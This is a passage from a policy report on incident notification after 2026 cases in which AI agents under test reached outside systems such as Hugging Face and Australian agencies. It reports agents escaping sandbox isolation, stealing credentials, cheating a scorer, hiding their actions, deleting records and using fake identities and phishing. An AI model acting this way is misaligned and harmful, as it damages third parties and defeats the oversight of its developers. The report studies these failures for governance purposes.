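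Employees who are covered have strong protection. Once an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints every quarter with directors and officers, except those a complaint accuses.

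SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover many people who might see a dangerous test. An engineer who builds the sandbox may have no formal responsibility for safety incidents, and because the law refers only to employees, it is unclear whether contractors and outside evaluators are covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but a dangerous test may be legal. Even a covered employee who fears that a planned hacking test could damage a local clinic's computers is probably not describing a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Nor does SB 53 protect an employee who warns the clinic directly.

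Illinois's SB 315 copies California's rules for covered employees but goes further by amending the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. That Act already protected employees who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so developers' staff there depend on the state's general labour law. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers contractors as well as employees, to people who report breaches of the Act.

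None of the four laws requires a developer to warn its own employees about the hazards of a particular test. SB 53 and the Illinois law require companies to tell covered employees about their right to report a danger, either on a workplace notice or in writing every year, but not about the danger itself. The AI Act's duty to inform workers applies when an employer is about to use a high-risk AI system on them at work. Since 1990, American laboratories have had to train staff about chemical hazards before their first assignment. A similar briefing before a capability test could cover what the model might try, which of the company's systems it could reach and how to shut it down. Colleagues whose accounts and machines share the network may not know this, though the people running the test presumably do.

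### Where no reporting rule exists

Most other governments have gone less far. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Their review covered risk assessment, independent evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Rules were most often missing for incident reporting, where they recorded 78 confirmed absences and 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of report.

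Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had only the duties that come from EU law. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for staying silent. Only three of the 27 provisions had both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a rule that gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample requires companies that build models to report serious AI incidents by law.

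Some countries use older reporting systems instead. South Korea asks financial companies to report AI incidents to their usual supervisor, and India routes some through its cyber-incident team, which asks for reports within six hours. These systems already have staff and a way to receive reports, but their rules were written for other kinds of incident, so companies may not have to report an AI failure that leaks no personal data and interrupts no service. India's planned national database of AI incidents carries no penalties, in the hope that companies will be more open, an approach some experts also wanted for laboratory accidents.

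The survey is a working paper, and its counts depend on how its researchers divided up each law. It covers only AI-specific rules, so a country without one may still require companies to disclose a break-in under its ordinary computer-crime or data-protection law. The researchers' four-part test looks for a duty to report to an official body, so a duty that passes may still leave the victim uninformed.

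## AI tests that reached outside organisations in 2026, and when those affected were told

In 2026, AI models under test or in training got into computers belonging to companies and government agencies that had no part in the work. None of the new AI laws in Europe or US states required the developers to tell the owners. Some owners were told on the day a developer traced the intrusion to its own model, and one was told nearly six weeks after that.

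The table gives five dates for each of the best-documented cases. Irregular is a security company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking skills.

| Case | Intrusion | First detection | Developer learns its model did it | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
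| Anthropic models at three organisations, in Irregular's tests | From April | 23–24 July, by Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July for two, later for the third | 30 July |
| Anthropic model in an earlier Irregular test | January | August, by Anthropic | August | By the time of publication | September |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | Unclear | Late July | 29 July | Unclear | 4 August |
| Meta model in Irregular's tests | Unclear | Late July | Late July | Unclear | Week of 3 August |
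| Google model at three companies, in Irregular's tests | May | Late July | Late July | Unclear | 18 September |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July, by the institute | By 4 August | Unclear | 4 August |
| OpenAI agents at four Australian agencies | June | Mid-August, by OpenAI | Mid-August | 10, 18 and 24 September | Late September |

The longest delays came before anybody noticed. Anthropic found its January intrusion about seven months late, and OpenAI took about two months to find the Australian ones. The reporting deadlines in the American state laws would not have shortened those delays, since none starts until the developer has reason to suspect an incident. Once the developers knew, some notifications were faster than others. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and Anthropic told two of its victims within three days, but OpenAI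 waited nearly four weeks to contact any Australian agency.

Most of these dates come from the organisations that ran the tests. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such incidents, and the table leaves out most of those organisations.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

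Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

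Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to a timeline by the blogger Dubach. On 16 July it announced the attack and said it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that an AI agent was at work but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

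The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack with its agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems on 19 July. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

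OpenAI notified Hugging Face about as quickly as it could once it knew. But Hugging Face had shut the intruders out a week earlier, so the notice came too late to limit the intrusion. Hugging Face did learn from it who had broken in, which a victim needs to know to judge whether criminals hold its data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said after the announcement that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

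OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of a software service that the agents shared, and they took the service offline. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

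Disclosure inside the company failed in those weeks. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the agents' message board in early July or understand its significance, although other staff had seen the agents' messages. Boston University made a similar mistake with its tularemia cases in 2004.

OpenAI was much quicker to tell JFrog, the company that makes the software service. On 6 July, one day after responders found the damage, it reported the flaw that the agents had exploited. Security researchers have an established practice of reporting flaws to a program's maker, so OpenAI's staff knew whom to tell and what to send. They had no comparable routine for warning organisations that a runaway test might reach.

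The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so promises to publish a safety report when a model is released to the public would not have covered it.

The independent investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but not of when OpenAI's staff knew about it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' account, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment. Hugging Face could dispute OpenAI's account of the contacts on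 17 and 20 July if it were wrong, but the claim that OpenAI knew nothing before then rests on OpenAI's word.

### What Anthropic found in its old test records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, all in tests that Irregular had built. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

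- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's infrastructure.
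- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not reviewed its records. The three-day wait from 24 July included a weekend, but calling that day would have been better, since a company can't replace stolen credentials until it knows about the theft. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its account on 30 July. It had told the operators of the public site that carried the malicious package, but did not mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems that had run it.

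The review also missed an intrusion from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, in a set that the first search had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and said it had notified everyone affected.

In September Anthropic also corrected its July account, which had attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had acted recklessly. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

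Anthropic blamed the errors about the models' beliefs partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Putting speed first was reasonable there, because the victims could secure their systems without an account of the model's reasoning. But a company needs to know promptly that somebody has erased its data so that it can restore a backup. Anthropic should have told the owner of the deleted records as soon as it knew, even if it was not ready to tell the public.

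### Whether Irregular or the developers owed notice

The four developers published their cases over seven weeks. OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July of an incident involving OpenAI models during the same kind of exercise. OpenAI made this public on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its own case that week. Google followed on 18 September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the staggered announcements made the incidents look like separate escapes, although the main cause was one supplier's misconfigured test environment. She dates the incidents to May, but only some happened then, and Anthropic's go back to January.

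The companies also give different accounts of who told whom. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, which matches OpenAI's and Google's accounts, but Anthropic says it notified Irregular. Irregular warned OpenAI two days later, so Anthropic's discovery may have prompted Irregular to check its other clients' tests.

There is a good case for making the vendor, Irregular, responsible for notifying those affected. When a toxic chemical escapes, American right-to-know law requires the owner or operator of the site to make the emergency call, whoever manufactured the chemical. Irregular ran the test environment from which the models reached outside systems. It could also compare incidents across its clients. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a model that attacked a real organisation with the same name as a fictional target. If this was the same organisation each time,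 only Irregular was well placed to tell it that several developers' models had broken in.

The developers supplied the models and decided to test them without the usual safeguards. A vendor that depends on a few large clients also has reason to protect them from embarrassment. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Irregular later said that by then it had told every developer concerned, including Google. A duty of confidence to clients may explain why it didn't answer the reporter, but should not have stopped it from warning the companies whose systems the models had entered.

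Whichever company discovers an intrusion first should tell the victim immediately, and the other should then add what it knows. For now the testing contract would have to require this, because the American state laws don't cover most outside testers. If the duty is shared, each company may assume the other has told the victim. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular as saying that "affected entities were contacted as part of the investigation", but Irregular did not say in that statement who contacted them or when. Both companies should therefore remain responsible until the victim confirms receiving the warning.

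### Unsanctioned actions in a government's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

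In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to win approval for it. University of Minnesota researchers had deliberately tried something similar on the Linux kernel in 2020. Nobody planned the deception this time, but the maintainers still faced a fake contributor with harmful code. The agent also sent phishing e-mails to real developers, according to Martin. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

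The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. It published an account on 4 August. OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in the incident the same day, as CyberScoop reported.

AISI reported faster than Google did, and it had no product to protect. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that the model in AISI's test had internet access on purpose, a risk that Irregular's clients had not knowingly taken. Contact with outsiders was therefore foreseeable, and AISI could have prepared a list of whom to notify, as *The Menlo Report* recommends. That list should have included public code-hosting sites, which could have removed the fake accounts and warned any developers the agent had approached.

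### Cases that came out through the press

Google confirmed its three intrusions only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. In one, Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In the other two, it used credentials it had found online. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google told the *Guardian* that it had not thought public disclosure necessary because the model had not damaged the companies. Google also said the model had stopped each time when it realised the company was real.

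Google also said it had notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. If it did so promptly, it met the more urgent obligation, because the victims could then change their passwords and decide for themselves whether to speak publicly. But the absence of damage is a poor reason not to publish, particularly when the developer is judging its own model. Google's silence also meant that for several weeks anyone assessing Irregular's tests did not know about three intrusions. Google could have published that number without naming the companies.

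OpenAI discussed a case involving a German wiki only after a Reuters story. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company did not immediately explain why it had waited. In a public statement, OpenAI said that it needed to disclose more about misalignment, or model behaviour that the developer did not intend, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use.

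The lack of a standard reasonably explains why developers are unsure what to publish, since they often see odd behaviour in tests and most of it affects nobody else. But it does not justify delay in telling a website's owner that an agent has interfered with the site, because the owner's interest does not depend on how the industry classifies the behaviour.

### The Australian agencies

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model was trying to work out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. It could not find the figures, so it broke into a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, took internal files and login credentials, and left files of its own behind. These details come from *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

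OpenAI's agents also accessed three other agencies' websites that month. They took system settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and survey totals from Victoria's health department. They tried to bypass the access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the material they downloaded there appears to have been public. OpenAI said the agents had taken no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies.

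The Medicare task was an ordinary research question, unlike the hacking exercises at Hugging Face and Irregular, so a rule requiring advance notice of dangerous-capability tests probably would not have covered it. Reports differ on whether OpenAI was training or evaluating the model. Either way, the duty to give notice of an incident has to depend on what the model did to somebody else's system.

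OpenAI found the intrusions in mid-August, while reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told the agencies on these dates:

| Agency | Notice from OpenAI | Approximate wait after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | Nearly four weeks |
| Victorian Department of Health | 10 September | Nearly four weeks |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | 18 September | Nearly five weeks |
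| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 24 September | Nearly six weeks |

OpenAI notified Services Australia exactly twelve weeks after the intrusion. It e-mailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Such an address is poorly suited to urgent warnings, because the people who read the messages may have no security role and may mistake a warning for a hoax. The public learned of the Medicare breach later in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York. He said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken so long to alert the government.

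OpenAI apologised in late September and admitted that it should have given an earlier warning. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary committee on AI, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon apologised again. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the agencies, and because the situation was new. He added that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

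OpenAI's wish to be accurate cannot justify nearly four weeks of silence. The wish is understandable, because OpenAI was reconstructing events from two-month-old records and a false alarm could have wasted the agencies' time. But a first message needed only to name the website and the date and say that an agent had probably taken login credentials. Callers who report a chemical release under the 1986 right-to-know Act likewise give only what they know so far. OpenAI had also faced a similar situation in July, when it told Hugging Face about its agents' probable role on the day it found the evidence, long before it finished investigating.

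Kwon gave a second reason when the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Technical staff are the right people to tell first, because they can reset a server's passwords and a minister cannot. OpenAI's mistake was to rely on a general inbox to reach them and then leave the agency to inform the rest of the government.

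Jo Briskey, the Labor politician who chairs the committee, called the episode "utterly unacceptable". Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's e-mail. This makes the delay look worse, because Australia had no other warning, and it shows how much a duty to notify depends on the tester's own searches. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases. That is reassuring, though its first search in July had missed an intrusion.

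The government set up a task force to investigate the breaches and is considering whether they broke Australian law. It is also considering a rule that would make companies report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome one.

Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened. For example, he said, in the week before the hearing it had told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another intrusion. He also said that OpenAI had begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet activity.

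## What companies and regulators changed after the 2026 test incidents

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on 20 July 2026 and told Hugging Face the same day that they were probably responsible. It seems to have had no legal duty to do so. The table shows who would have had to report the intrusion, and by when, under the main laws that might apply. Its deadlines run from 13 July for Hugging Face, which had found the intruders by then, and from 20 July for OpenAI.

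| Law | Who would report | To whom | Latest date | Main doubt about whether it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | Nobody was hurt, and no known damage came near $1 billion |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | OpenAI | European AI Office | 25 July | A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage |
| EU data-protection law | Hugging Face | A national data-protection authority and sometimes the people affected | 16 July for the authority | It covers only personal data |
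| California's data-breach law | Hugging Face | Affected Californians | 12 August | It covers only certain kinds of personal data |
| US computer-misuse law | Nobody | Nobody | None | It punishes intrusions but does not require anyone to report them |

### Whether SB 53 covered the intrusion

Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident plainly doesn't cover the intrusion, because those parts require death, injury or a catastrophe.

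The law's provision on deception is harder to dismiss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents sent messages through channels OpenAI had not authorised, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says that they tried to hide what they had done. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills. But OpenAI could reply that using an unauthorised channel is not deception, and that agents trying to cheat on a test had not raised the risk of catastrophe.

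The state is probably reading the wording correctly. The result is still odd, because hundreds of agents breaking out of isolation and attacking a company together is the kind of evidence about catastrophic risk a state would want to see.

Even on the broader reading, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. An earlier trigger for reporting would have been more useful. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours to report the compromised service that its responders discovered on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would not require such an early report, because those states define an incident in almost the same way as California.

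SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. If OpenAI broke its own procedures by letting the evaluation continue after the June alert, California might be able to seek a penalty, even though it did not consider the intrusion reportable.

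Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and an incident could include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Wiener has a good argument that it would have come closer to covering the intrusion. But such behaviour counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about catastrophe. SB 1047 would not have required anyone to tell Hugging Face either.

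### What European, data-breach and computer-misuse law required

OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The intrusion fits that description far better than it fits California's.

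OpenAI's best defence would be the AI Act's exclusion for research before a model goes on the market, since the main model involved in the attack was a prototype OpenAI never planned to sell. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The exclusion does not cover tests on a model already on sale in the EU, and the two models' contributions to the attack would be hard to separate. The EU's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, so a company that missed a deadline in July faced little immediate risk.

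Data-breach law puts the duty to disclose on whoever holds the data, which in this case was the victim. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the national authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. California's law requires businesses to notify affected residents, and since January 2026 they have had to do so within 30 days of discovering the breach.

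These rules make sense for criminal intruders, who will never come forward, but work less well when the intruder is a company with complete logs of what its agents took. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from its own records, and it did not know who held its data until OpenAI called. A data-breach law could easily require an organisation that finds it has entered somebody else's system to tell the owner, who could then warn the people whose data was there.

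The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI set its agents a hacking test but did not send them to Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone at the company intended the access. The Act also lets victims sue, but not over the negligent design of software. Hugging Face could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. But a victim can't sue until it knows who broke in, and the Act doesn't require intruders to identify themselves.

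### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the takeover because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The Next Web noted that the takeover did not clearly fit the EU code's categories either.

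OpenAI published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. They apply to behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, whether or not it breaches anyone's security. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to tell the public. They put each case on one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the tracks as follows.

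| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require notice to outsiders or a wider safety review | None |

OpenAI said that the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the third track. The framework would therefore have set no deadline for publishing the company's worst known incident, but might have given OpenAI six business days to publish a case in which a model hid a mistake from a user. The EU code instead sets its shortest deadlines for some of the gravest harms. Complicated cases take longer to understand, but OpenAI could publish a short first notice within six days and add the analysis later, as it did in July.

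The framework came with six reports. In one, from October 2025, a model that could not find a source for an answer uploaded a file to a temporary hosting site and later tried to cite it. In another, from April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link. CNA describes a third, in which an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating.

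Other developers can use these reports to look for the same behaviour in their own models. The reports don't show how often it happens, and OpenAI said they were neither a complete account nor representative of the most severe cases. The October report appeared about eleven months after the event, so the new targets would be a large improvement if OpenAI meets them.

The main weakness is that OpenAI's own staff decide what counts and what to publish. Its leaders could again decide that a case needs no report because it resembles an earlier one. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

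### Notices to more than 100 organisations

OpenAI uses separate criteria for notifying outsiders. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, OpenAI said in a post on 25 September that it was telling organisations when a model might have bypassed their security controls or made an online service less available, or when misaligned behaviour had otherwise harmed their websites or services. OpenAI also notifies owners when it is unsure whether they meant data to be public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones* (2026).

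The activity that OpenAI has found falls into five categories:

- getting round access controls
- using login credentials or keys that somebody had left exposed
- typing commands or database queries into a website to make it do something its owner did not intend
- reaching the internal workings of running software
- "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's sites, for instance by using a public wiki as a message board

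OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system. Some recipients were governments and universities, partly because OpenAI often directs agents doing research towards authoritative public sources. MeriTalk cites newspaper reports that the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. OpenAI generally withholds names when that protects the affected parties, and lets recipients decide whether to go public.

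These criteria are sensible because they do not depend on damage. Bypassing a password is enough to warrant notifying the owner. Treating private notice and publication as separate decisions also removes an excuse for delay, since a company can warn a website's owner while still deciding what to tell the press.

The notices come from OpenAI's search of about 50 petabytes of old logs, which it is working through month by month using nearly 7,000 specialised chips. AI systems screen the records in three rounds, and people then examine each remaining case. The search costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but it expected more cases to emerge, some of them months old.

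That is a serious effort, but software reads nearly all the records, so a person may never see an intrusion that the screening misses. Anthropic's first search in July missed an intrusion because it left out a set of transcripts. OpenAI could ask outsiders to check a random sample of the records its systems dismissed to get some idea of how many cases remain.

A case in New South Wales suggests that OpenAI has become faster at warning people. On 29 September it found that agents had entered a state government website in June and reached old, non-public data on bushfires. It told the state and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the *Guardian*. Services Australia had waited nearly four weeks after discovery to be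 told. Two days may still be too long if an agent has taken a working password, but the wait probably made little difference here because the data was old and the intrusion had happened three months earlier.

OpenAI has also offered credits from a $1 billion fund called Daybreak as part of its response in Australia, and set up a working group to make recommendations before the end of the year. Credits may help an agency improve its security, but they are a poor substitute for paying its costs, especially if the agency can spend them only on OpenAI's products.

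### OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. Several outlets called this a reversal, but Diario TI noted that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to the governor asked for consistent state and federal rules and did not mention SB 53 by name.

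OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its private data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also wants stronger protection throughout development against models bypassing a company's internal security controls.

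The proposal would fix a gap, because a deadline that starts on discovery does not help when an intrusion goes unnoticed for months. The word "could" is also valuable because it would cover behaviour that threatens an outsider, even if nobody has yet suffered a loss.

The definition is also too narrow because the conduct must threaten both a third party's security controls and its confidential information. An agent that erased a manufacturer's order book without reading it, or took a hospital's website offline, might not qualify. OpenAI's own notices already cover lost availability and other harm to websites, so the company is asking for a law that requires less than the company now does voluntarily. The wording quoted in the press requires monitoring but does not mention telling the victim.

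A better amendment would require developers to tell both the state and the system's owner whenever a model enters, damages or disrupts an outside system without permission, including during a test. The reporting period should start when the developer has good reason to believe this has happened, as it does in New York, so that developers can't delay reporting until they finish investigating. The state could accept a short first report and let developers report minor cases in a monthly list.

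California's legislature had only ten days left to act, because it normally cannot pass bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year. A new legislature convenes in December. Australia's government is separately considering its own reporting rule.

In November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which advises California on how to carry out SB 53. The report describes the law as a way to avoid choosing between making rules early, when AI is changing so quickly that they may be bad ones, and waiting for evidence, which could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and governments then check the claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information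 about serious incidents.

That approach is reasonable for risks that only the developers understand well. It is weaker for incidents, because officials can't check a report that the law never required. California therefore needs a better definition of an incident as well as better-trained inspectors. The Carnegie report drew on people who know the subject closely, some of whom have since joined organisations with a stake in it. The report discloses that one member of its writing group now works for the state office that receives incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

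### AI tests and the rules for other high-risk research

Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI models, has proposed holding AI tests to the standards of other high-risk research. AI testers could take on three duties modelled on the rules for gene splicing, pathogens and chemicals: notice before a test, outside review, and a deadline for reporting accidents.

Advance notice would have to go mainly to a regulator, since a model could reach almost any computer on the internet. Europe's 1990 directive on modified micro-organisms, which required laboratories to notify an authority before first using their premises, is a workable precedent. An AI company could likewise notify a regulator before first using a sandbox for models with their safeguards off. The notice would describe how the sandbox blocks internet access, who watches the logs, and who can stop a run at any hour.

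Advance notice to a regulator might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, so its notice would have described an isolated sandbox, and a regulator would probably have accepted it. A duty to notify again after a containment failure would have been more useful. After finding damage on 5 July, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was safe to restart its hacking evaluations two days later. Boston set a similar condition for restarting tularemia research after the 2004 infections.

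Outside members would bring different knowledge. On American biosafety committees, they represent the surrounding community. An AI company has no equivalent community, but it could appoint people who defend the kinds of systems an escaped model might reach, such as the security manager of a hospital or a code-hosting site. These members could ask whom the company would call if the sandbox failed. They would need to sign confidentiality agreements but should be free to warn the regulator.

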